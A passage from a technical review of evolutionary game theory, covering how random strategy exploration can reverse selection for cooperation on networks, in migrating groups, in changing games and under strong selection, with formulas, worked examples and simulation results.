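| close to 0 | 1.68 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 3.09 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 6.63 | 3.30 |

With separate goods and b = 2c, selection turns against cooperation at about u = 0.05. With a divided good worth 0.9 times its cost, the change occurs just above u = 0.1. Unlike a single star, this network can support cooperation because the two hubs sometimes compete with each other's leaves, and a hub surrounded by cooperators earns far more than a leaf.

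For the divided good with b = 0.9, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, average cooperation falls from 50.56% at u = 0.01 to 49.92% at u = 0.2, then rises to 49.95% at u = 0.5. McAvoy and Wakeley found the same pattern on both of their networks. Where selection favoured cooperators at low exploration rates, more exploration first reduced their frequency and later increased it. They contrast this with a 2017 study by Florence Débarre, in which frequencies moved in only one direction on networks where every position is alike.

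The average also falls and then rises on the regular tree with four neighbours, where everyone's position is the same, so this pattern does not require unequal positions. Whenever selection favours cooperation at low u and opposes it at higher u, the average must fall below one half and then rise back towards it as u approaches 1 and payoffs lose all influence.

### Groups linked by migration

Many populations consist of groups with little movement between them. Biologists have long expected this to favor altruism, because individuals who stay near their birthplace live among relatives, so altruists are likely to help other altruists. But these relatives also compete with each other for places.

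Débarre (2019), in *Imperfect strategy transmission can reverse the role of population viscosity*, examined how unfaithful transmission affects this balance. The paper uses an island model, in which the population is divided into groups of n individuals and altruists help the other members of their group. Each offspring moves to another group, chosen at random, with probability m, the emigration rate. If people imitate instead of reproducing, m is the probability that the role model belongs to another group. With some probability, an offspring ignores its parent's strategy and draws one at random. Débarre calls this probability μ, but it corresponds to u below because it is the probability of a redraw. The draws may be biased, which shifts the neutral baseline and changes the strength of selection's effect but never its direction.

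Débarre compared three life cycles: death-birth updating, birth-death updating and the Wright–Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the whole population at each step.

Under death-birth updating, altruism wins if relatedness within groups, R, exceeds a ratio C/B. Relatedness here means how much likelier two group members are to be identical by descent than two members of different groups, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. C is the full effect of an altruist's behaviour on its own fitness, and B is the full effect on an individual's fitness of altruism among its group-mates. Both include competition for places as well as the cost and benefit of helping. Write K for (1 − m)²/n + m²/(N − n), where N is the size of the whole population. Then

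C/B = [c + (b − c)K] / [b − (n − 1)(b − c)K].

K measures how strongly group members compete with one another. Over the range that Débarre considers, K falls as emigration rises. This lowers C/B, so altruists need less relatedness. The exploration rate does not appear in this ratio and acts only through relatedness, which falls as either m or u increases.

Débarre's main example has 15 groups of four individuals, with b = 15 and c = 1. Here b is the total effect of help from all three group-mates. The model's equations give these values for three emigration rates:

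| Emigration rate m | Relatedness needed (C/B) | Relatedness at u = 0.05 | Relatedness at u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At u = 0.05, selection opposes altruism when almost all offspring stay in their group, favours it at m = 0.2, and opposes it again when most offspring leave. With very little emigration, group members compete almost entirely with each other, so altruism could succeed only if nearly all of them were identical by descent, which even modest exploration prevents. As emigration increases, it at first reduces this competition faster than it reduces relatedness, but eventually relatedness becomes too low for selection to favour altruism.

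### When more emigration helps altruists

Earlier theory had found that when transmission is nearly faithful, less emigration either helps altruists or makes no difference. Débarre calculated how unfaithful transmission must be for more emigration to raise the frequency of altruists. The threshold depends on the life cycle.

Under death-birth updating, starting from very low emigration, it is

u = [(n + 1)c − b] / [(2n − 1)b − (n − 1)c]

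if b is less than (n + 1)c. In groups of four with b = 3 and c = 1, this is 1/9, or about 0.11. If b is larger than (n + 1)c, as in the example with b = 15, the first increase in emigration helps altruists at any exploration rate above zero.

Under the Wright–Fisher process, the frequency of altruists is highest in a fully mixed population when u exceeds 1 − √(1 − c/b), which is 0.034 for b = 15 and c = 1. As the population grows, the threshold under the birth-death process approaches the same value. In the example with 60 individuals, the birth-death threshold is 0.026, and when u is above it, every increase in emigration raises the frequency of altruists.

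The effect of *staying put* can reverse in this way without the direction of selection reversing. Under the birth-death and Wright–Fisher processes, altruists always remain below the neutral frequency, which is the frequency that random draws alone would produce. Débarre's 2017 work already showed that selection cannot favour altruism under these two processes on any regular structure, whatever the mutation rate. When more emigration helps altruists under these processes, it brings them closer to the neutral frequency, but selection still acts against them.

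Under death-birth updating, both reversals can occur. In the table, increasing emigration from m = 0.01 to m = 0.2 at u = 0.05 turns selection in favour of altruism, and increasing exploration from u = 0.05 to u = 0.1 at m = 0.2 turns selection against it. A finding that "mutation reverses the effect of population structure" could refer to either reversal. The first concerns whether mixing the groups would help cooperators, and the second concerns whether cooperators do better or worse than chance in the groups as they are.

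Débarre checked the calculations with simulations of 100 million generations at δ = 0.005. The effect of emigration was stronger at δ = 0.1. It persisted when group sizes varied at random, and in calculations where individuals interacted across groups as often as offspring moved between them. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on weak selection or perfectly equal groups, although all these tests used small groups.

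### Games that change with behaviour

Cooperation may also change the game itself, for example by keeping a shared pasture productive. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* uses McAvoy and Wakeley's formula to find how exploration affects cooperation in such cases. In its main example, two neighbours who both cooperate move to a donation game with benefit b₁, while any other combination of strategies leads to one with a lower benefit b₂. The analysis approximates the changing games by a single fixed game with the same average payoffs.

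Let T be the ordinary benefit-to-cost threshold on the same network at the same exploration rate. The paper's result for b₁/c can then be written as

T − (T − 1)/2 × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

The bonus for mutual cooperation lowers the threshold, but exploration still raises it. On a large tree where each individual has four neighbours, a bonus of half the cost reduces the threshold from 4 to 3.25 when exploration is rare and from 10.1 to about 7.8 at u = 0.5. If the bonus is twice the cost, however, the threshold is 1 at every exploration rate for which σ is above 1. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma once the bonus exceeds the cost, because a player whose partner cooperates then earns more by cooperating too.

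Joined stars are far more sensitive to exploration than the tree. The paper averages each individual's payoff over its neighbours, which gives two very large joined stars a threshold of 2.5 when exploration is rare, compared with 4 for the tree. For stars of 100 individuals each, without any bonus, the formula with exploration gives a threshold of about 4.5 at u = 0.01 and 23.6 at u = 0.1, while the tree's threshold at u = 0.1 is 4.8. Joined stars therefore support cooperation better than the tree when exploration is rare, but much worse when one update in ten is random.

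The reason is that nearly all the competitors for a hub's place are leaves of that hub. These leaves received the same help, so a cooperating leaf is at a disadvantage against a defecting one. This hardly matters when exploration is rare, because the leaves of one star almost always have the same strategy. Exploration makes their strategies differ, and defecting leaves then win more of the contests. A bonus for mutual cooperation equal to half the cost lowers the threshold at u = 0.1 to about 18, which is still very high.

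The paper also covers the snowdrift game, in which both players receive the benefit if at least one cooperates, and two cooperators share the cost. Selection favours cooperation in this game when b₁/c exceeds 1/2 + 1/σ, a threshold that does not depend on b₂. On the four-neighbour tree, the threshold rises from 1.10 under rare exploration to 1.16 at u = 0.1 and 1.32 at u = 0.5, so exploration can reverse selection in this game as well. But if b₁ is more than 1.5 times the cost, selection favours cooperation at every exploration rate on the tree, because σ stays above 1.

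The same paper reports that, without mutation, changing games make cooperation *harder* in the snowdrift game. This result comes from a different definition of success, not from the absence of mutation. Here, cooperation succeeds if a single cooperator takes over more often than it would by chance. When the paper instead compares cooperators' chance of taking over with defectors' chance, b₂ drops out of the condition even without mutation.

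### Recognition by phenotype

When cooperators help those who resemble them instead of their network neighbours, the number of random strategy changes in the whole population matters more than the rate per individual. *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008) models cooperators who help only individuals with exactly the same phenotype, where phenotypes form an endless line and mutation moves offspring along it. In a large population, the threshold for b/c is about 2.15 when strategy mutation is vanishingly rare and about 2.57 at u = 1/(2N), or one random draw of strategy in the entire population every two generations.

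*Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* gives an explicit threshold for a finite set of phenotypes. The formula is simplest when phenotypes have very many independent traits and cooperators help only exact matches. With M = Nu/2 for strategy mutation and V = Nv/2 for phenotype mutation, where v is the chance that an offspring's phenotype mutates, selection favours cooperation if

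b/c > [4V² + (8M + 6)V + 4M² + 8M + 3] / [4V(V + M + 1)].

In a well-mixed population of 1,000 with v = 0.002, the threshold is 1.6 when strategy mutation is very rare, 2.2 at u = 0.001 and 6.9 at u = 0.01. On the four-neighbour tree, an exploration rate of 0.01 raises the threshold by only 2%. The effect is smaller on the tree because neighbours who share a strategy by descent usually inherited it from a recent common ancestor, which leaves little time for a random draw. In the well-mixed population, the common ancestor of two individuals typically lived hundreds of generations ago. Even a low exploration rate then gives either line many opportunities to change strategy, so individuals who look alike are no longer especially likely to share one.

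Phenotype mutation can counteract this up to a point. Faster mutation makes two individuals who still match more likely to have a recent common ancestor, so a match is better evidence that they share a strategy. But with a fixed number of phenotypes, very fast mutation makes unrelated individuals match by chance. The threshold is therefore lowest at an intermediate mutation rate and grows without limit as the rate approaches either extreme.

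## When nearly all changes are random: a calculation for any network and any strength of selection

The exact results so far allow any exploration rate but assume weak selection. In 2025, Mittal and colleagues presented a method that allows any strength of selection on any network but requires nearly all strategy changes to be random. It starts with a population in which everyone changes strategy independently, then adds the influence of neighbours as a small correction. In this limit, a reversal can occur even on a regular network, though not in the prisoner's dilemma.

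### Starting from independent individuals

Suppose first that everyone ignores everyone else. Each time an individual reconsiders, it switches from defection to cooperation with one fixed probability and from cooperation to defection with another. If these are 20% and 30%, it cooperates 20/(20 + 30) = 40% of the time in the long run. The baseline, ⟨x⟩⁽⁰⁾, is the average of these long-run frequencies over the population. The frequencies can differ between individuals, which is useful for modelling people, and Mittal and colleagues also apply the method to switching probabilities measured in experiments.

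Now let the switching probabilities depend slightly on what others do, with γ measuring how much. The long-run average frequency of cooperators becomes

⟨x⟩ = ⟨x⟩⁽⁰⁾ + γ⟨Δx⟩⁽⁰⁾,

plus terms in γ² and higher powers, which are negligible when γ is small.

The correction follows from the fact that, in the long run, every individual takes up cooperation as often as it gives it up. If its neighbours make it take up cooperation more often, it spends more time as a cooperator, until it also gives up cooperation equally often. For each individual, we calculate how much social influence adds to the frequency of taking up cooperation and subtract how much it adds to the frequency of giving it up. The individual's correction is this difference divided by its total switching rate, and the average over all individuals is ⟨Δx⟩⁽⁰⁾.

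Both flows depend on the neighbours' strategies, which usually makes them hard to calculate. A population of 1,000 has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible configurations, and copying makes some far more likely than others. But when γ is small, the correlations that copying creates are proportional to γ, so they change the average only by an amount proportional to γ². To first order, one can therefore treat each individual's strategy as an independent, possibly biased coin toss. The superscript (0) indicates that the calculation assumes this independence.

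### What a little copying adds

Mittal and colleagues apply the method to pairwise comparison with random flips at rate μ, so γ = 1 − μ. If μ were 1, every update would be a flip and each individual would cooperate half the time, so the baseline is one half.

Call the updating individual i and the neighbour it looks at j. Copying changes something only if their strategies differ. In the independent population, i defects and j cooperates with probability 1/4, and the reverse is equally likely. Let j's lead be its payoff minus i's, and let F(lead) = 1/(1 + e^(−β × lead)) be the probability that i copies j. The balance then gives

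⟨x⟩ ≈ ½ + (1 − μ)/8 × average of [F(lead when j cooperates and i defects) − F(lead when j defects and i cooperates)].

The average runs over all individuals i, the neighbours of each, and the coin tosses that decide what everybody else does. The formula holds for any selection intensity β.

Under weak selection, F is almost a straight line, ½ + β × lead/4, so only the average difference between the two leads matters. To find it, keep everyone else's strategy fixed and compare the two cases. Mittal and colleagues add up each individual's payoffs over all its neighbours, and three kinds of encounter contribute to the difference:

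- In their encounter with each other, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. This makes j's lead S − T in the first case and T − S in the second, a difference of 2(S − T).
- Each link from i or j to a cooperating third party contributes R − T.
- Each link from i or j to a defecting third party contributes S − P.

If i has kᵢ neighbours and j has kⱼ, they have kᵢ + kⱼ − 2 links to third parties between them, and on average half of these lead to cooperators. The average difference in j's lead is therefore

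Δ = 2(S − T) + (κ − 1)(R + S − T − P),

where κ is the average of (kᵢ + kⱼ)/2. Mittal and colleagues write it as κ = (k̄ + k̄ₙₙ)/2. Here k̄ is the mean number of neighbours in the population. To find k̄ₙₙ, one takes the average number of neighbours that each individual's neighbours have, and then averages this over all individuals. If everyone has k neighbours, κ is just k.

The frequency of cooperators is then ½ + (1 − μ)(β/32)Δ, and selection favours cooperation when Δ is positive, that is, when

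(κ − 1)R + (κ + 1)S > (κ + 1)T + (κ − 1)P.

This is the structure-coefficient condition of Tarnita and colleagues with σ = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is also the value for a well-mixed population of κ + 1 individuals. So when behaviour is nearly random, a network with four neighbours per person affects selection in the same way as a well-mixed group of five people. The formula is also correct when everyone is linked to everyone, since κ is then N − 1.

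Mittal and colleagues point out that McAvoy and Wakeley's method leads to the same condition. Their method treats selection as a small correction, while the newer one treats copying as a small correction, so both apply when selection is weak and copying is rare.

The condition is also the same if random changes are redraws instead of flips. But the effect on average cooperation is about twice as large with redraws at the same nominal rate, because a redraw pulls the share of cooperators towards one half less strongly than a flip.

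### Every prisoner's dilemma loses

With the payoffs of the donation game, the difference becomes

Δ = −2b − 2κc,

which is negative on every network, however large the benefit.

The first term arises because the cooperator and the defector are neighbours, so the defector receives b from the cooperator it is compared with and gives nothing back. The second term is the cost of cooperating, which a cooperator incurs on each of its links. Help from the pair's other neighbours cancels out on average, because those neighbours cooperate half the time whatever the cooperator or defector does.

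Consider a large network in which everyone has k neighbours and there are few short loops. When exploration is rare, cooperators cluster. If a cooperator and a defector are linked, the cooperator's other neighbours include, on average, one more cooperator than the defector's other neighbours do. The b it receives from this extra cooperator offsets the b it gives the defector, so its average payoff is kc lower than the defector's. Frequent exploration removes the extra cooperator, which increases the deficit to kc + b. With four neighbours, b = 5 and c = 1, the average deficit grows from 4 to 9.

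On such a network, selection under pairwise comparison therefore opposes cooperation in the donation game whether exploration is rare or frequent, so there is no reversal. In simulations, Mittal and colleagues did find prisoner's dilemmas in which selection supports cooperation under rare exploration, but these were on unequal networks.

The effect on behaviour is small. With κ = 4, b = 5, c = 1, β = 0.1 and μ = 0.9, Δ is −18 and the formula gives an average cooperator frequency of 49.4%, about 0.6 percentage points below one half.

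In the frequent-exploration limit, selection opposes cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, on every network and at every selection intensity. This follows from the three contributions to Δ. Since T > R > P > S, the differences S − T, R − T and S − P are all negative. So for any two neighbours, and any strategies among the rest of the population, j's lead is smaller when it cooperates than when it defects. F rises with the lead, so i is less likely to copy cooperation than defection. F need not be linear for this argument to hold. Mittal and colleagues do not give the argument in this form, but their calculations agree with it. In the family of games they examined, selection favoured cooperation only in harmony games, where cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does.

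Selection can favour defection even in a harmony game. Take R = 1, T = 0.9, S = 0.1 and P = 0 on a network with four neighbours each. The left side of the condition is 3.5 and the right side is 4.5, so selection favours defection. Cooperating always raises the individual's own payoff by 0.1 per link, but it raises the payoff of the neighbour it is compared with by 0.9. In donation game terms, selection favours cooperation only if the cost is negative and the cooperator's own gain per link exceeds b/κ, which is 0.225 here.

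### A stag hunt that changes sides

A reversal on a regular network can occur only in a game where pairwise comparison supports cooperation when exploration is rare. One candidate is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each hunt a hare alone. Its payoffs satisfy R > T > P > S, so it is best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Suppose R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and everyone has four neighbours.

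The result for rare exploration comes from birth-death updating. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that pairwise comparison behaves like birth-death updating under weak selection without mutation. They used an approximation for large networks on which everyone has the same number of neighbours, more than two. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) proved that σ is (N − 2)/N for birth-death updating on any isothermal network, where the total strength of an individual's links is the same for everyone. Every regular network with equally strong links is isothermal.

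In a large population, σ is therefore close to 1, and the condition is R + S > T + P. When this condition holds, cooperation earns more on average than defection against a partner who is equally likely to do either, and game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant. In the example, R + S is 0.8 and T + P is 0.5, so selection favours cooperation.

When nearly all changes are random, the two sides of the κ condition are 3 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 2 and 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so selection favours defection. The game, the network and the update rule are the same as before.

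A cooperator still does better than a defector against third parties, earning 0.4 on average against someone who cooperates half the time, while a defector earns 0.25. But when the two neighbours meet each other, the cooperator gets −0.2 and the defector 0.5. With only three third parties each, this one encounter outweighs the rest, and Δ is 2 × (−0.7) + 3 × 0.3 = −0.5. With six neighbours, Δ is +0.1 and selection favours cooperation. More neighbours therefore help cooperation in this game, because the two neighbours' encounter with each other becomes a smaller part of their payoffs. Under death-birth updating with rare exploration, by contrast, more neighbours make cooperation harder.

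Exploration does not have to be nearly total for this stag hunt to change sides. The reasoning that gave neighbour correlations under death-birth updating also works for pairwise comparison. Under weak selection, about half of the comparisons between unlike neighbours end in copying whatever the payoffs, which keeps neighbours somewhat alike. On an infinite tree where everyone has k neighbours, the correlation q between neighbours satisfies the same equation as before, with 1 − u replaced by (1 − μ)/(1 + 3μ). The structure coefficient is then

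σ = (k − 1)(1 + q) / [k + 1 − (k − 1)q].

This formula combines the two approaches and is not a published result. It gives the following values for four neighbours:

| Flip probability μ | Correlation between neighbours, q | σ under pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.309 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| close to 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

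Selection favours cooperation in the stag hunt when σ is above (T − S)/(R − P) = 0.7, and σ falls to that value at μ ≈ 0.29. With β = 0.1, average cooperation is about 51.1% at μ = 0.1 and 49.93% at μ = 0.5. At μ = 0.9 it is within 0.02 percentage points of 50%, because payoffs then have little influence.

The table also shows that σ is already much closer to its frequent-exploration limit than to 1 at μ = 0.5, where half of all updates still involve looking at a neighbour. Weak selection and a network without short loops help σ approach this limit, so the approach may be slower in other cases.

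### Unequal numbers of neighbours

On an unequal network, κ is larger than the mean number of neighbours. A well-connected individual is a neighbour of many others, so it counts many times in k̄ₙₙ. This is why people tend to have fewer friends than their friends do. Mittal and colleagues measure the inequality by ε = k̄ₙₙ/k̄ − 1, which is zero when everyone has the same number of neighbours.

For games with T > S, the κ condition can be written as

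(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1).

If everyone has four neighbours, the right-hand side is 5/3, or about 1.67. If the mean is still four but ε is 1, neighbours have eight neighbours on average, so κ is 6 and the right-hand side falls to 7/5, or 1.4. For the stag hunt above, the left-hand side is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so even when nearly all changes are random, selection narrowly favours cooperation on the unequal network but not on the equal one.

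A star with one hub and nine leaves is an extreme case. The mean number of neighbours is only 1.8, but each leaf's only neighbour is the hub, which has nine, so k̄ₙₙ is 8.2 and κ is 5. The threshold is 1.5, compared with 3 for a ring, where everyone has two neighbours.

Two networks with the same distribution of neighbour counts can also differ in κ. Links between hubs and poorly connected individuals raise κ more than links between hubs do. Mittal and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity helps only if it affects specific properties of the network, and under weak selection κ is the only property that matters. Triangles and longer loops do not affect κ, although they do matter under death-birth updating.

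Heterogeneity can bring a stag hunt past the threshold but never a prisoner's dilemma, because the threshold stays above 1 for any κ and (R − P)/(T − S) is below 1 in every prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, heterogeneity is slightly worse for cooperation. When b = 5 and c = 1, raising κ from 4 to 6 changes Δ from −18 to −22, because cooperators incur the cost c on more links.

The advantage also depends on adding up each individual's payoffs from its neighbours. Many models, including that of Allen and colleagues, average these payoffs instead. Repeating the derivation with averages gives a condition of the same form, but 1/κ becomes the average of (1/kᵢ + 1/kⱼ)/2 over the same pairs of neighbours. The resulting κ cannot exceed the mean number of neighbours. For the ten-person star it is exactly 1.8, which raises the threshold from 1.5 to 3.5. With averaged payoffs, inequality in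 the number of neighbours therefore either leaves the threshold unchanged or raises it.

This is a substantial qualification for human populations. Summing payoffs makes sense if a person with many contacts collects more from them and others judge that person by the total. If people instead compare how well a typical encounter goes, the network has the opposite effect.

### When payoffs decide every comparison

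As β grows, F approaches a step function. In the limit, an individual always copies a neighbour with a higher payoff, never copies one with a lower payoff, and copies one with an equal payoff half the time. The bracket in the formula for ⟨x⟩ is then the probability that a cooperating j outscores a defecting i, minus the probability that a defecting j outscores a cooperating i, with ties counting as half.

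Average payoffs are no longer enough to find these probabilities, because it matters only which payoff is higher, not by how much. But the calculation is still small in the coin-toss population. For each link between i and j, it requires only the number of cooperators among the other neighbours that only i has, among those that only j has, and among those they share. These three numbers are independent and follow binomial distributions. If everyone has four neighbours and no two neighbours share one, each of the first two numbers ranges from zero to three, so there are 16 combinations to check for a link. Mittal and colleagues sum over all combinations and all links.

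The donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 shows how this works. A cooperator pays 4 in total and has given 5 to the defector next to it. It comes out ahead only if it has at least two more cooperators among its three third parties than the defector has. The chance of this is 7/64, while the defector comes out ahead with a chance of 57/64. The bracket is −50/64, and at μ = 0.9 average cooperation is

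½ − (0.1/8) × (50/64) = 49.02%.

Selection at full strength thus lowers cooperation by about one percentage point, compared with 0.6 points at β = 0.1 in the straight-line approximation. A larger benefit does not change this, because one additional cooperating neighbour only makes up for the help the cooperator gave to its rival. The cooperator still needs a second one to cover its costs.

The contest is much closer in the stag hunt with four neighbours, where the cooperator outscores the defector in 29 of 64 cases and loses in the other 35. Selection still favours defection, but only slightly, with average cooperation of 49.88% at μ = 0.9.

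Triangles in the network start to affect cooperation once selection is strong. If two neighbours in the donation game share another neighbour, that shared neighbour helps both of them or neither, so it cannot help the cooperator outscore the defector. When every linked pair shares one neighbour, the cooperator's chance of outscoring the defector falls from 7/64 to 1/16, and average cooperation falls from 49.02% to 48.91%.

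The formula also limits the effect of selection in this regime. The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. To first order, the average can differ from one half by at most (1 − μ)/8, whatever the game, the network or the selection intensity. At μ = 0.9, the limit is 1.25 percentage points. The effect stays small even under strong selection, when payoffs decide the outcome of every comparison, because comparisons are rare. Mittal and colleagues do not state this limit, but it follows from their expression.

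A population of two linked individuals is small enough to solve exactly, so it can be used to check the first-order formula. The exact factor in front of the bracket is (1 − μ)/[2(1 + 3μ)], while the first-order formula gives (1 − μ)/8. The approximation is about 8% too small at μ = 0.9 and 38% too small at μ = 0.5. It gives the correct sign at every μ for two individuals, but in larger networks correlations between neighbours can also change the sign, as in the stag hunt.

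Few calculations in this field work for any strength of selection. As Allen and colleagues note in the paper on isothermal networks, finding the outcome of evolutionary games on networks is NP-hard when selection is not weak, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The new method is consistent with this because its expansion applies where the correlations created by copying have almost disappeared, whereas in the hard cases they can extend across the whole network.

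### Why death-birth updating ends differently

Under death-birth updating on a tree, Allen and colleagues' threshold for b/c is finite whenever u is below 1. With four neighbours and u = 0.99, selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds about 530, a ratio far too high for most purposes. Under pairwise comparison in the same regime, selection does not favour cooperation however large the benefit is.

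The difference arises because a cooperator has different rivals under the two rules. Under death-birth updating, its rivals are two links away, so on a tree the benefit it provides stops helping it as clustering disappears, but does not harm it. Under pairwise comparison, its rival is a neighbour and so receives the benefit.

The two rules therefore reverse selection in different games. On a large tree-like network with four neighbours each, the limits are as follows:

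| Update rule | σ when exploration is rare | σ when nearly all changes are random | Games in which selection turns against cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1.67 | 1 | (T − S)/(R − P) between 1 and 1.67 |
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 0.6 | (T − S)/(R − P) between 0.6 and 1 |

The ratio is above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma. Death-birth updating can therefore reverse selection in a prisoner's dilemma on this network, but pairwise comparison under weak selection can do so only in milder games, such as some stag hunts and harmony games.

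Birth-death updating matches pairwise comparison when exploration is rare, but gives yet another result when nearly all changes are random. On a very large network, Allen and colleagues' formula for σ under this rule approaches −1 as u approaches 1. Selection then favours cooperation only if S + P > R + T, so cooperators would have to leave their neighbours with *lower* payoffs than defectors do. Nearly all newcomers have random strategies in this limit, so an individual does not spread its own strategy by reproducing more. Payoffs matter only because successful neighbours are more likely to replace an individual, and a cooperator makes its neighbours more successful. The κ condition therefore applies to any network, but only under pairwise comparison.

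## Simulations with strong selection and intermediate exploration

The exact results hold only when selection is weak or almost all changes are random. Neither condition is met when people respond strongly to payoffs and explore in 1% or 10% of their updates, and no general formula gives the outcome in such cases. Researchers therefore simulate the process many times and measure what happens.

These simulations have used three measures. The first is the long-run share of cooperators, and the second is the threshold payoff at which that share is one half. The third is a gradient, defined for each current number of cooperators as the probability that this number rises at the next update minus the probability that it falls.

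Most of the simulations use pairwise comparison and add up each individual's payoffs over its neighbours. Several also set R = 1, P = 0 and S = 1 − T, so the temptation T is the only free parameter. This is a donation game with benefit b = T and cost c = T − 1. The benefit is five times the cost at T = 1.25 and 201 times at T = 1.005. If T is below 1, the cost is negative and the game is a harmony game.

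### Finding the payoff at which selection changes sides

Mittal and colleagues varied inequality in the number of neighbours while keeping the mean fixed. They started from random networks in which everyone had about the same number, then rewired links one at a time and kept only the changes that increased inequality. They built 100 networks for each setting and ran 100 simulations for each combination of exploration rate and selection intensity. Every run began with a random mix of strategies. They discarded the first 2,000 generations and averaged cooperation over the next 4,000, where one generation is as many updates as there are individuals.

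To find the threshold, they ran the game at evenly spaced values of T, dropped the values at which cooperation was clearly above or below one half, and repeated the search within the remaining range. When random variation prevented further narrowing, they fitted a straight line to the results and took the value of T where it crossed one half. A threshold above T = 1 means that selection favours cooperation in at least some prisoner's dilemmas.

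When exploration was rare, the more unequal networks had thresholds above 1 under both weak and strong selection. At μ = 0.9, every threshold was below 1, so selection favoured cooperation only in harmony games. On the more unequal networks, frequent exploration therefore turned selection against cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas between the two thresholds.

Networks on which everyone had nearly the same number of neighbours showed no such reversal in the prisoner's dilemma. Their threshold was already close to 1 when exploration was rare. If everyone has four neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.8 when nearly all changes are random, so selection reverses only in games where cooperating is better for the individual anyway.

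Selection intensity made little difference on these near-regular networks. In the frequent-exploration limit, it makes no difference for this family of games if everyone has exactly k neighbours. A linked cooperator and defector are then equally likely to be the one with more cooperators among their other neighbours, so differences between those neighbours give neither strategy an advantage. The threshold is T = k/(k + 1) at every selection intensity. This result follows from the formula of Mittal and colleagues, although they do not state it.

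On unequal networks, stronger selection raised the threshold when exploration was rare and lowered it when exploration was frequent. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the increase is due to hubs, which have a disproportionate influence on everyone else. The decrease probably occurs because, under strong selection, a hub outscores a neighbour with few links whichever of them cooperates. The comparison then depends on who has more links and hardly at all on which strategy is better. Consistent with this, inequality helped cooperation less at μ = 0.9 when selection was strong, especially on networks with many neighbours per person.

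The effect of the number of neighbours also depended on the exploration rate. At μ = 0.9, a higher mean number of neighbours made the conditions for cooperation easier to meet on every network. With rare exploration, a lower mean number helped, except on the near-regular networks.

The thresholds for rare exploration are less reliable than those for μ = 0.9. On a very unequal network, a population can settle near full cooperation or near full defection and stay there for thousands of generations. Runs of 6,000 generations may therefore reflect which state the population reached first rather than how much time it would spend in each over the long run. This problem does not arise at μ = 0.9, because the starting mix soon stops affecting the population.

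### Why unbiased switches hurt clusters

Random switches from cooperation to defection are as likely as the reverse, but under strong selection the new defectors spread while the new cooperators disappear. On a square lattice where everyone has four neighbours, with T = 1.005 and β = 10, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4.02, while each of its neighbours earns 2.995. A neighbour that compares itself with the defector copies it with a probability above 99.99%. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −0.02, while its neighbours earn 1.005, so it almost certainly returns to defection the next time it compares itself with a neighbour.

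Defectors limit their own spread because they reduce each other's payoffs. Two defectors side by side earn 3.015 each, and a cooperating neighbour copies one with a probability of only 55%. In a block of four, each defector earns 2.01, less than the surrounding cooperators, so cooperation spreads back into the block. Clusters of cooperators can recover this way, but they shrink if random switches create new defectors faster than cooperators can replace them.

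Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, measured the damage in populations of about 1,000 individuals with four neighbours on average. Their exploration rate m is the probability that an individual flips its strategy *after* a pairwise comparison, so payoffs lose all influence at m = 1/2. They averaged 500 runs of a million updates each, starting with either 20% or 80% cooperators. On the networks where everyone had four neighbours, both starting points led to the same result:

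| Network | Payoffs | Cooperators at m = 0 | Cooperators at m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four neighbours each | Summed | 58% | 41% |
| Random, four neighbours each | Averaged | 60% | 44% |
| Square lattice | Summed | 55% | 28% |

One random flip per hundred updates was enough to turn a majority of cooperators into a minority. Average cooperation changed by 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with typically less than one point under weak selection.

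Averaging payoffs over four neighbours has the same effect as dividing β by four, so the first two rows also show that the result hardly depends on the exact intensity of selection. The lattice lost more cooperation than the random network. Ichinose and colleagues suggest that clusters on a lattice tend to be local and separated, which may prevent cooperators from expanding. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, exploration also raises the threshold for cooperation more on a lattice than on a tree.

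These results show that strong selection can produce a reversal on a regular network, but so far only in an extremely mild dilemma. At T = 1.005, the cost of cooperating is only 0.5% of the benefit. The game is so close to the border with the harmony games that a threshold slightly above the border would be hard to distinguish from T = 1. The results therefore need not conflict with those of Mittal and colleagues, who found no reversal in the prisoner's dilemma on near-regular networks. Without exploration, one strategy eventually takes over, so the figures for m = 0 describe balances that lasted throughout the runs, not permanent ones.

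### Other lattice models

Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, found an effect in the same direction in a harsher game. The model places 10,000 individuals on a square lattice, each with eight neighbours, and all update simultaneously. The payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and T between 1 and 2. Individuals that explore choose a new strategy at random. After 10,000 rounds, Takesue averaged cooperation over the next 2,000, with four runs for each combination of settings.

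At β = 10 and low temptation, cooperators were numerous without exploration, and their share fell as exploration increased. It rose again only when exploration was so frequent that behaviour became almost random. Random behaviour gives a share of one half, so the cooperators' share must have been below one half before it rose towards that value. The pattern therefore implies a reversal in the games where cooperators had been a majority, although Takesue did not look for the exploration rate at which their share crossed one half.

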